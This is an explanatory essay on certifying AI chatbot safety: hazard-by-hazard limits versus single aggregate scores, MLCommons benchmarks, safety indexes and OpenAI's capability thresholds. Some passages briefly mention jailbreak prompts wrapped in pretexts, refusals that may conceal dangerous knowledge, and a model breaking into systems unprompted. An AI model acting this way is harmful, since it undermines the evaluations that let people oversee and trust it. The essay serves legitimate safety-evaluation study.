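# Certifying AI systems hazard by hazard or by a single safety score

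## Hazard categories, limits, margins and aggregate scores

In AI safety certification, a responsible body examines an AI system and states that it keeps within set limits on harm when people use it under set conditions. A chatbot may encourage a user to self-harm, defame a politician, help with a fraud or explain how to culture a pathogen. Testers usually sort such harms into hazard categories, each with its own set of test questions. Whoever decides whether the system passes can hold each category to its own limit, or combine all the results into one safety score and set a limit on that. With the same test results, a system can pass under one rule and fail under the other.

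Part of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which describes a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, follows the OECD's definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, while risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. Tests of chatbot responses measure hazards. To estimate risk, an analyst would also need to know how often people make requests like those tested, what they do with the answers and how bad the outcome is.

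### From prompts to a violation rate

MLCommons began with a written standard that defines 12 hazard categories and lays down, for each, which responses are acceptable. Under "indiscriminate weapons", for instance, a response may describe such weapons, but it violates the standard if it enables, encourages or endorses making one. Contractors then wrote the prompts, 1,000 per category in the official set, which MLCommons keeps confidential so that developers cannot tune their systems to it. Some prompts ask for the hazardous thing outright. Others wrap the request in a pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. The system under test answers each prompt once, with no follow-up, and a panel of language models marks each response as violating or not, while people check a small sample. The violation rate is then a simple proportion:

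violation rate = unsafe responses ÷ all responses × 100%

Over the prompts of one category this gives a category rate, and over all prompts a pooled score.

The rate gives every violation the same weight, so a sentence that encourages a would-be poisoner counts as much as a working synthesis route. Each violation also counts toward the category of its prompt, a limitation that Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if a prompt about defamation draws a response that defames nobody but assists a crime, the violation enters the defamation rate. A category rate is therefore the rate at which prompts about that hazard draw unsafe answers of any kind.

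The marking itself can be wrong, sometimes badly. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the test, in which a single automated marker flagged 4.8% of 560,170 responses as unsafe. Three human annotators checked 660 flagged and 660 unflagged responses, and judged 302 of the flagged ones harmless and 88 of the unflagged ones unsafe. If those proportions held across the full set, the true rate would be near 15%, about three times the measured one. That figure is probably too high, because the sample leaned towards the systems and categories with more flags. Even so, an error of this kind can be larger than the differences between systems that a limit is supposed to catch. The later version uses the panel of models, which MLCommons tuned to let few unsafe responses through, accepting more false alarms.

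### What a certificate claims

A certificate makes a claim about a system's use, whereas a benchmark result records only how the system answered one set of prompts. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual process in safety-critical engineering. Engineers identify the hazards, assess their likelihood and consequences, devise safeguards and write down safety requirements. They design the system to meet those requirements, then verify that they built it correctly and validate that it suits its purpose. They keep monitoring it in service, and in some sectors they must also obtain formal certification. Engineers use test results mainly for verification and validation. They have to rely on testing more than usual with machine learning, because the available methods of formal proof do not scale to large neural networks.

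A safety case links the evidence to the claim. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its safeguards include a cap on the force it can apply and dependable control software. In a factory, the robot mainly endangers the workers who service it, and the best safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they begin. The application also matters for language models. Vidgen and colleagues contrast an assistant in a doctor's office with a tool for creative writers.

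A certificate therefore has to specify both the conditions of use and the exact system. Under the MLCommons rules for the 2024 version, a model with a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) counted as untested, and a company that advertised a result could not change the system's weights, safety features or system prompt.

Good test results alone are not enough to certify a system. Vidgen and colleagues write that their benchmark has only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one shows only that the testers found none. The certifying body also needs a limit it can defend and some allowance for what the test missed before it can conclude that a system with few violations is acceptable.

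### Limits and margins

A limit is the highest violation rate, risk or capability level that the body accepts for a hazard category. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite a US aviation limit on events in the world, under which the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A 1% limit on the violation rate applies to test responses, and relating it to events in the world requires a separate argument. Vidgen and colleagues observe that a rate of 5% does not in itself indicate a high or low risk, and they expect cutoffs would have to differ between hazards.

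The margin is the distance that the body requires between the measured result and the limit. Measurement laboratories use a close equivalent, the guard band, because an instrument that reads just under a limit may be reading slightly low. IUPAC's reference dictionary defines a *guard band* as the interval between a tolerance limit and the corresponding acceptance limit. The tolerance limit applies to the true value and the acceptance limit to the measured value. Setting the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit lowers the chance of accepting a bad item but raises the chance of rejecting a good one. ISO/IEC (2012) describe the choice of acceptance limits as a balance between these two errors, the "consumer's risk" and the "producer's risk".

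A laboratory may also choose to apply no margin. TÜV's *Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* makes this the default for the testing company's reports. Staff compare the measured value with the limit and report a pass or a fail without taking measurement uncertainty into account.

The simplest margin for violation rates is a factor m, so a system with limit L must have a measured rate of L/m or less. With a limit of 1% and a factor of 2, the measured rate must be 0.5% or less. In a laboratory, a guard band scales with measurement uncertainty, but the margin for an AI system must also allow for requests that no tester wrote. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert attacker who adapts to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers than their own prompts do.

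### Propensity and capability

A violation rate measures a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes propensities, which are what a system tends to do, from capabilities, which are what it can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Under this definition, a refusal is poor evidence of inability, since a system that declines a request has not tried.

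*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers experimental support for distinguishing capabilities from propensities. It extends item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate a test-taker's ability to the difficulty of each question, to cover propensities. The researchers built benchmarks for four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capability profiles, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. None of the four is a hazard category, so the finding supports the general distinction but is only indirectly relevant to weapons or cyber attack.

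The distinction matters in practice for those hazards. Suppose a model can guide a skilled person through making a pathogen but refuses 999 in 1,000 such requests. Its violation rate is only 0.1%, yet a wrongdoer who finds a phrasing it doesn't refuse gets access to all of its relevant knowledge. A weak model that answers every request has a violation rate of 100% but may provide nothing beyond what a search engine would.

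Developers' safety frameworks deal with this through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to added safeguards. McDermid and colleagues describe an early version of Google DeepMind's framework, with "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Koessler and colleagues think limits on risk itself are better in principle, but they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because they consider risk estimates still too unreliable. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of measurement for the most powerful models. Material changes in a model's capabilities or propensities can oblige the developer to reassess its safety framework.

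A pooled violation rate is calculated from counts of responses, so it cannot include a capability level, which is a position on a scale of ability. Combining the two into one number requires putting them on a common scale first, and there is no neutral way to do that.

### Formulas for combining results

A test covers k hazard categories. In category i the testers send nᵢ prompts and find uᵢ unsafe responses, so the violation rate is rᵢ = uᵢ/nᵢ and the share of safe responses is sᵢ = 1 − rᵢ.

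The **pooled rate** divides all violations by all prompts:

R = (u₁ + … + uₖ) / (n₁ + … + nₖ)

The number of prompts in each category acts as its weight here, whether or not anyone intended that. In the 2024 MLCommons set, 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts concerned hate, so a pooled rate over that set would have been 63% a hate score. (MLCommons did not pool them in that version, and in the 2025 version each category has the same number of prompts.)

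The **weighted arithmetic mean** puts the weights in the open:

W = w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ, where the weights sum to 1

This is a compensatory rule with fixed trade-offs between categories. If weapons has twice the weight of privacy, a two-point fall in the privacy rate offsets a one-point rise in the weapons rate.

The **geometric mean** multiplies the safe shares and takes the k-th root:

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ)^(1/k)

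The geometric mean penalizes uneven results, and a safe share of zero in any category brings the whole score to zero. But most safe shares are close to 100%, where the geometric and arithmetic means are almost the same. If the formula is applied to violation rates instead, one category without any violations gives a perfect overall score of zero, regardless of the results in the others.

The **lowest category result** is the simplest worst-case score:

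M = the smallest of s₁, …, sₖ

The **all-must-pass rule** gives a verdict and no score. A system passes only if

rᵢ ≤ Lᵢ/mᵢ in every category i

where Lᵢ is the limit and mᵢ the margin factor, with mᵢ = 1 for no margin. When all categories share the same limit and margin, the rule amounts to a cutoff on M. When they differ, M cannot settle the matter, because a violation rate of 0.9% may be fine for sexual content and far too high for weapons.

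### A worked example

Suppose two systems are each tested on six hazard categories, with 2,000 prompts per category. System A gives 4 unsafe responses (0.2%) in each of five categories and 60 (3%) in the weapons category, for a total of 80. System B gives 16 (0.8%) in each of the six categories, for a total of 96.

| Rule | System A | System B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 0.67% | 0.80% | A ahead |
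| Weighted mean, 25% on weapons and 15% on each other category | 0.90% | 0.80% | B ahead |
| Geometric mean of safe shares | 99.33% | 99.20% | A ahead |
| Lowest category result | 97.0% | 99.2% | B ahead |
| Limit of 1% in every category | Fail | Pass | B accepted |
| Same limit, margin factor 2 | Fail | Fail | Neither accepted |

A wins on the pooled score because five very good results outweigh one bad one. The weighted mean reverses the order once weapons gets more than about 21% of the total weight, compared with 17% under equal weights, so a fairly small disagreement about weights is enough to change the ranking. The geometric mean still ranks A first, despite its reputation for penalizing weak results.

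With a limit of 1% and no margin, each category may have at most 20 violations, and only A's weapons result exceeds that. A margin factor of 2 lowers the maximum to 10, so B fails in all six categories, while A still fails only in weapons.

System A gives 44 more unsafe answers about weapons than system B, and B gives 60 more than A about everything else. Someone must decide how much a violation of each kind matters before any formula can be used to determine which system is worse.

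### Three positions

Supporters of a single score argue that a decision about a system needs one number, and that a good formula can express how much each hazard counts. Supporters of separate limits argue that a system must stay within its limit in every category, because a good record on one hazard does not undo a breach on another. Others want an overall limit as well as the category limits, because risks that are tolerable one by one may add up to an intolerable total. Koessler and colleagues note that the EU AI Act takes this third approach for high-risk systems, requiring both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. In the example, if a pooled limit of 0.7% applied alongside the category limits of 1%, A would fail on weapons and B would fail on the total.

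Much of the dispute is about whether a good result on one hazard may offset a bad result on another, since any average can hide a critical failure. Some of it is empirical, because it depends on whether failures in different categories are related. If one trick for getting round a model's refusals works across all six categories, the six results are less independent than they look, and combining them into a single number loses less information. If failures are unrelated, a good result on fraud gives little reassurance about weapons. However the results are combined, 2,000 prompts are unlikely to expose a failure that occurs once in a million requests. Another question is who sets the limits and margins, and on what grounds; the 1% and the factor of 2 above were arbitrary. Separate certificates may also miss harms that need two abilities at once, such as a fraud that takes both persuasion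 and hacking, when each ability is under its own limit.

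## The case for a single overall score

Companies, hospitals and regulators have to make yes-or-no decisions about whether to release, buy or allow an AI system. Ghosh and colleagues included an overall grade in the AILuminate benchmark so that people without technical training could answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?" They also grade each hazard category separately, for specialists who want to know where a system is weak. With only the category grades, a hospital would need its own way of weighing 12 grades for each system, or 180 for the 15 systems in the benchmark's English results. Supporters of a single score think that experts should do this weighing once and publish their method.

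Vidgen and colleagues compare safety grades to age ratings for films, star ratings for cars and traffic-light labels on food, all of which people use without knowing the underlying measurements. They write that a better score should mean a safer model for companies that build products on someone else's model.

A certifier can get a single answer by averaging the results, by requiring a pass in every category, or by taking the lowest category grade. Supporters of averaging therefore rely on further arguments about precision, ranking and total harm to justify letting a good result in one category offset a bad one in another. MLCommons has used overall grades both with and without such offsetting, so its benchmark is a good place to compare them.

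### MLCommons' two grading systems

Version 0.5 of the MLCommons AI Safety Benchmark, from 2024, tested systems in seven hazard categories. For each category, MLCommons calculated the system's violation rate, compared it with that of a reference model and assigned one of five grades, from low to high risk. The system's overall grade was the worst of its seven category grades. The working group also considered using the most common grade or the best, but chose the worst to reduce the chance of overstating a system's safety.

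Vidgen and colleagues tested 13 openly available chat models from 11 providers, without naming the models. They rated five as high risk overall, four as moderate and four as moderate-low. Three of the five high-risk models were high risk in every category, so using either the most frequent or the highest grade would have given the same overall result. The other two had a better grade in at least one category, so their overall result depended on the rule for combining grades.

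AILuminate, which MLCommons launched in December 2024, has 12 categories and calculates the overall grade from all responses together. Ghosh and colleagues define a system's score S as its violation rate, and then divide it by the reference system's score:

S* = S(system) / S(reference)

They do this once for each category, using only the responses to that category's prompts, and once for all responses pooled. The same scale then converts each result into a grade.

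| Version 0.5 grade | Violation rate | AILuminate grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.1% or less | Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Moderate-low | Half the reference rate or less | Very Good | Half the reference rate or less |
| Moderate | Similar to the reference | Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Moderate-high | 2 to 4 times the reference | Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
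| High risk | Over 4 times the reference | Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

AILuminate grades systems against a reference set by the two "accessible" systems that do best on the benchmark. Ghosh and colleagues count a system as accessible if it has relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The reference score is the worse of the two systems' scores, both overall and in each category, so at least two accessible systems are guaranteed a Good or better.

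In their account of the grading system, Ghosh and colleagues give no reason for dropping the lowest-grade rule. One possible reason is that the rule gets harsher as categories are added. Suppose a system deserves the same grade in every category, and each category grade has a 5% chance of being too low through random error. If the errors are independent, the overall grade will be too low 30% of the time with seven categories and 46% of the time with 12. If the results are pooled instead, adding categories adds data, which reduces the random error in the overall grade.

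But pooling can hide a bad category. A system could have one-fifth as many violations as the reference in 11 categories and three times as many in the twelfth. If the reference has the same violation rate in every category, the pooled ratio is (11 × 0.2 + 3) / 12, or 0.43. The system would be graded Very Good overall despite being Poor in one category. If MLCommons still used the lowest category grade as the overall grade, the system would be Poor overall.

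### Later results

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English results for 15 systems, mostly models from 2024 such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It rates four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none Excellent. The system rated Poor is a version of OLMo, which MLCommons included as a control because it was older and its developers had done less to make it safe.

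MLCommons has since added French and is developing Chinese and Hindi versions. It also has a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. This benchmark uses the same hazard categories and grading method, and measures how much a system's results worsen under attack. In MLCommons' draft Chinese results, 3 of 15 anonymous systems are graded Very Good, 10 Good and 2 Fair. A buyer would still need the underlying scores to choose among the 10 Good systems.

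### Precision

Pooling reduces random error because it uses more responses. If testers draw n prompts at random and the true violation rate is r, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(r(1 − r) / n)

For a true rate of 1%, this is 0.31 percentage points with the 1,000 prompts of one category and 0.09 points with all 12,000.

The difference matters most for strict limits. To be Excellent in one category, a system may give at most one unsafe answer in 1,000. A system whose true rate is 0.2%, twice the limit, would still pass about 41% of the time. Over 12,000 prompts, the same limit allows 12 unsafe answers, and a system with an overall true rate of 0.2% would pass only about 0.5% of the time. In this example, the overall grade is much better than a category grade at distinguishing a system that meets the 0.1% limit from one at twice that rate. But the extra precision applies only to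 the average, and the weapons rate is as uncertain as before.

Pooling does not remove systematic marking errors either. Ghosh and colleagues consider these the largest source of error in their benchmark, and warn that a system's error band can span several grades. Their panel of models tends to mark harmless answers as unsafe, but the researchers argue that the effect on grades is substantially smaller because the reference system's score has the same bias.

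This works well if false alarms inflate both scores in the same proportion, but less well if the panel flags a fixed share of harmless answers. Suppose the panel wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers, and the true rates of harmful answers are 2% for the system and 10% for the reference. The measured rates are then 11.8% and 19%, so the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.62, and a system that deserves a Very Good gets a Good.

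### Ranking systems

An all-must-pass rule doesn't rank systems within the passing or failing group, so it can't help a buyer choose between systems that all pass or all fail. In the English results, Mistral Large is rated Fair overall on its own and Good with a filter on its output, so a buyer can see that the filter is worth having. If both versions exceeded the limit in some category, an all-must-pass rule would fail both, and the buyer would not see the improvement.

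Even with an overall grade, the ranking of systems can depend on the test conditions. In MLCommons' French results, Mistral Large with its filter is rated Very Good and Google's small open model Gemma 2 9b is rated Good. In English, their grades are reversed.

Systems are also comparable only if their developers take part. The French results list models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit their results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks remains sparse. A supporter of single scores could argue that customers can demand one well-known number more easily than a dozen, although this is a guess about how companies would respond.

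### Expected harm as a common unit

A violation rate for defamation and one for weapons are both percentages, but they measure different things. Risk analysis has a standard way to combine them, which is to estimate how much harm each hazard can be expected to cause and add up the results. For hazard category i, let dᵢ be the number of such requests that users make in a year and rᵢ the violation rate. Let pᵢ be the probability that an unsafe answer leads to harm, and cᵢ the average severity of that harm, measured in money or lives. The expected harm per year is

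H = d₁r₁p₁c₁ + … + dₖrₖpₖcₖ

Up to a constant factor, this is the weighted arithmetic mean of the violation rates, with weights proportional to dᵢpᵢcᵢ. The formula therefore determines in principle what the weights should be, whereas a committee choosing them directly has to rely on judgement.

Expected harms can be added even if failures in different categories are related. If one trick defeats a system's refusals on fraud, weapons and self-harm at once, the harms will tend to occur together, but their expected total is still the sum of the three expected harms. A regulator who fears one enormous loss more than many small losses that add up to the same amount would need more information than this sum.

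Supporters can also argue that scoring systems by expected harm encourages developers to work where they can prevent the most harm. Under an all-must-pass rule, a developer has to fix the category that exceeds its limit, even if the same money would prevent far more harm in one that already passes.

Rough estimates of harm are sometimes enough to compare two systems. In the example of the two systems tested on six categories, system A gave 44 more unsafe answers about weapons than system B and 60 fewer about everything else. If real requests come in the same proportions as the test prompts, B causes less expected harm whenever an unsafe answer about weapons is on average more than about 1.4 times as harmful as one about something else. Few people would need an exact estimate to accept that unsafe answers about weapons are that much more harmful.

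Other comparisons depend on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system gets 100,000 requests for help with fraud in a year and 1,000 for help with weapons, and has a violation rate of 1% on both, so it gives 1,000 unsafe answers about fraud and 10 about weapons. If 1 in 100 of the fraud answers leads to a loss of $5,000, the expected harm from fraud is $50,000. If 1 in 100,000 of the weapons answers leads to an attack that costs $10 billion, the expected harm from weapons is $1 million, 20 times as much. But if only 1 in 10 million leads to such an attack, the expected harm from weapons is $10,000, less than that from fraud. Evidence that could distinguish between these two probabilities is hard to get because such attacks are so rare.

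MLCommons estimates only the violation rates. Its pooled score, which uses equal numbers of prompts per category, would rank systems by expected harm if the product dᵢpᵢcᵢ were the same in every category, which is very unlikely. The expected-harm argument therefore supports a single score with carefully estimated weights much more strongly than it supports the pooled scores available now. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung advise companies not to rely mainly on risk estimates yet, and that advice applies here too.

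### Other overall scores in 2026

Unlike AILuminate, which rates systems, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and existential safety. One domain includes results from other benchmarks, including those of the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. Seven experts then grade each company in each domain, weighting the indicators as they see fit. The institute averages their assessments and converts the result into a letter grade, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

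In the July 2026 edition, six of the nine companies have a higher overall grade than their worst domain grade. Anthropic has the highest overall score, 2.66 (a C+), but a D+ in existential safety. OpenAI has a C overall and a D+ in that domain, and Meta has a D+ and an F. The panel judged the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate", and a reader who saw only Anthropic's C+ would probably not realize this.

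Yet the lowest-grade rule would also lose information, because it would give an F to six companies whose overall scores range from 0.33 for the French company Mistral to 1.32 for Meta. The average reflects differences between these companies, such as Meta having published a safety framework, which Mistral has not done.

The weights are hard to examine because each expert applies their own and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Mistral objected to the index, telling the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, which it releases for others to download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral could more easily dispute specific weights if the institute published them.

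In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduces an index that it launched in December 2026 with 56 models. The index combines five evaluations to measure the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. The score is a mean of the two that gives more weight to refusals. The company includes harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

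Averaging a model's refusals of harmful requests with its answers to harmless ones lets helpfulness offset danger. Suppose the average gives refusals twice the weight of harmless answers. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 99% of harmless ones would then score 93%, and so would a model that refuses 96% and answers 87%. The first complies with two and a half times as many harmful requests as the second. The two may be equally good for a buyer choosing a general-purpose assistant, but a body that certifies safety would want to see the refusal rate separately.

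One of the five evaluations is modelled on *Fortress*, a Scale AI benchmark. Scale AI ranks models by their average risk score over three domains, which cover weapons, political violence and crime. Beside that score, it lists a separate figure for how often each model refuses harmless requests.

Artificial Analysis avoids some difficult decisions about how to weigh hazards by limiting what its index covers. The first version focuses on harms nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons, cyber attacks or child abuse. It leaves out bias and manipulation, which require judgement about the right answer, and privacy, where much depends on context. A score for a few similarly serious hazards is easier to defend than one that combines weapons with defamation, but it measures overall safety only across the hazards it includes.

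EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes a simpler formula, an index that scores models from 0 to 100 on four equally weighted dimensions. The dimensions are derived from the EU AI Act and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, among other sources. A model with a zero on one dimension and full marks on the others would get 75.

### Weighting by number of prompts

Critics of pooling object that its weights can be accidental. Hate made up 63% of the prompts in version 0.5 largely because the testers used templates that repeated the same sentence for many groups. Only 2,290 prompts, or 5%, concerned weapons.

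In that version, the reference model's violation rates ranged from 0.3% for weapons to 3.0% for sex-related crimes, and its pooled rate was about 1.2%. Suppose a system matched the reference in every category except weapons, where its rate was 10%, more than 30 times the reference. Its pooled rate would be about 1.7%, or 1.4 times the reference, which is a Good on AILuminate's scale. If each category counted equally, the system would be at 2.3 times the reference and get a Fair.

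AILuminate avoids this problem by using equal numbers of prompts for each hazard category, but that is also a choice of weights. An unsafe answer about defamation counts as much as one about weapons, and the pooled score depends on how the testers divide up the hazards. Child sexual exploitation, sex-related crimes and sexual content are separate categories, so together they make up a quarter of the score, while all indiscriminate weapons make up a twelfth. If MLCommons split weapons into chemical, biological and nuclear categories of 1,000 prompts each, their share would rise to three-fourteenths without any change in the danger.

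Supporters of a single score can answer that this objection is an argument for better weights. Anyone with the category results can calculate a weighted mean and publish the weights. Supporters can also argue that an all-must-pass rule involves trade-offs, since it treats a small breach in one category as worse than any number of violations within the limits elsewhere. This answer seems right, but weighting gives up the simplicity of pooling. Someone has to choose and defend the weights, and people who disagree about them will disagree about which system is safer.

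### Grades relative to other systems

Four of AILuminate's five grades depend on how a system compares with the reference, so they set no absolute limit on violations. MLCommons warns that a good grade means only that a system presents no more risk than accessible models do today, within the scope of the test.

Vidgen and colleagues considered fixed cutoffs, which are easy to understand, but found little evidence on where to put them. They also considered grading systems by rank, but a system's grade would then depend on which others MLCommons had tested, and a safe system could get a bad grade because the others were safer. The working group chose a reference model because it gives developers a target that someone has already reached and allows a different cutoff for each hazard. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and the standard to rise with it. This is a drawback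 for a certificate, because a system could drop from Good to Fair without changing.

The cutoffs can be very lenient. MLCommons' *GPT-4o mini (API)*, a results page for one system, lists the grade cutoffs for each hazard. For child sexual exploitation, a system can be graded Very Good with a measured violation rate of up to 11.3% and Good with up to 33.8%, which implies a reference rate of about 22.5%. False alarms probably account for some of that rate, but few people would consider violations in a third of answers a good result for this hazard.

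Separate cutoffs can also be looser for a more serious hazard. The limit for Very Good is 12.2% for weapons and 5.6% for hate, because the reference system did worse on weapons. In version 0.5, the reference system did better on weapons than on hate, so weapons had the stricter cutoff. Both versions base the cutoffs on how existing systems performed, without considering how serious each hazard is.

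Relative grading is a separate choice from pooling, since MLCommons also uses it for the category grades. A pooled score can have an absolute limit, such as the 0.1% maximum violation rate for Excellent. No system in the English, French or draft Chinese results has met that limit. Marking errors may make it unachievable, because even a perfect system will usually exceed it if the panel wrongly flags more than one harmless answer in a thousand. A system within the limit could give up to 12 unsafe answers to the 12,000 official prompts. If all 12 were about weapons, the violation rate in that category would be 1.2%.

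## The case for a separate limit for each hazard

One argument for separate limits is that hazards differ greatly in how much harm they can do and who suffers it, and they need different tests and safeguards. The leading AI developers already set separate thresholds for each domain when dealing with the most dangerous capabilities.

### Differences in severity

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI warns that the worst biological threats could kill millions. If a typical case of defamation did $100,000 of damage, a million cases would do as much damage as one attack that cost $100 billion.

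A weighted mean can reflect this difference, but then the smaller hazard barely affects the score. If weapons has a million times the weight of defamation, a system that defames someone on every request scores only 0.0001 percentage points lower than one that never does, and an equally small improvement on weapons would offset that. A smaller gap between the weights would make defamation count, but it would also let good results on defamation offset help with weapons. With separate limits, a certifier can be very strict about weapons and still hold defamation to a meaningful standard.

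Weights based on expected harm would be less extreme, because requests for defamation are probably far more common than requests for help with weapons, but these weights would depend on guesses about rare attacks. Separate limits don't require anyone to weigh defamation against weapons, although someone still has to decide how much of each is tolerable.

Some harms also leave no chance to correct a mistake. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes how Google DeepMind addresses harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that such risks call for a radically different approach from most others because developers cannot wait to see them happen before deciding what to do. A company can retrain its model in response to complaints about defamation, but it cannot recall a pathogen once someone has released it.

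One bad failure can also make a system unacceptable when the harm is much less severe. In the winter of 2025–26, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people. A good record on fraud or weapons would not have reduced the harm to those people. A pooled score would have counted the images as a fraction of all Grok's responses, most of which were presumably harmless.

### Differences in who is harmed

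When a good result offsets a bad one, the people who benefit are often not those who bear the risk. A company's customers may gain from a more helpful coding assistant, while the victims of a cyber attack may never have used it. Koessler and colleagues note that any criterion for accepting risk reflects an ethical view, which is rarely stated. Limits on risk draw mostly on the principle of utility, which concerns general welfare, but regulators can also use them to protect particular groups. In the United States, oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

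OpenAI similarly applies stricter rules for users it believes to be under 18, on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and it tests its models against these rules separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, covers six categories of such tests. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. Because teenagers are only some of the users, a model could become less safe for them even as its average over all users improved.

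### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI closely monitors three domains, which it calls Tracked Categories. A capability qualifies if it could plausibly lead to severe harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy, if testers can measure it, and if it makes possible something that people could not do with the tools of 2021. Each category has two thresholds.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
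| Biological and chemical | The model gives meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself complete the production of a biological threat |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal |
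| AI self-improvement | The model is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | The model fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024 |

The response to a High rating depends on the category. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires protection against theft of the model and, before release, safeguards against misuse. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own, which must be in place before large-scale use inside the company. For self-improvement, it requires only the protection against theft. If a model is rated Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate.

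OpenAI begins with automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The committee then recommends whether to go ahead, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

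This procedure is close to an all-must-pass rule, but it applies to residual risk rather than capability. A model can exceed a capability threshold and still be released if OpenAI judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk in that category. Weak capabilities in biology do not reduce the safeguards a model needs for cybersecurity.

### Tests and safeguards for each hazard

OpenAI's biology tests of Astra illustrate how hard it would be to put everything on one scale. The figures in brackets count every refusal as a correct answer.

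| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| High: virology problems | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| High: errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| High: practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| High: errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Critical: predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
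| Critical: predicting the effects of changes to a protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical: predicting which cells coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical: predicting how a virus and its host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for High and on none of those for Critical, so OpenAI rated it High. The first four results are percentages of correct answers, while the others include a correlation and a measure of how unlikely the observed mutations were according to the model's predictions. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless, so OpenAI's experts had to judge what each one implied for a would-be bioterrorist.

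The bracketed figures show that a refusal can count for or against a model, depending on the test. It lowers a violation rate, but in a capability test it may conceal knowledge, so OpenAI treats it there as a sign of danger. On the test of practical knowledge, this adjustment moved Astra from well below the threshold to well above it. If a developer added the two kinds of test together, more refusals would improve one part of the score and worsen the other, even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

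The tests also require different experts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, ran its own biology tests on Astra, while the security company Irregular tested its hacking ability. Few people could judge both sets of results, and a single score would still require both groups.

Safeguards also differ by hazard. OpenAI assumes that a novice building a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It therefore worries less about a single dangerous answer than about persistent questioning, which it tries to stop with refusals, blocks and bans. With cyber attacks, it must also consider that the model might break into a system unprompted, which banning malicious users would not prevent.

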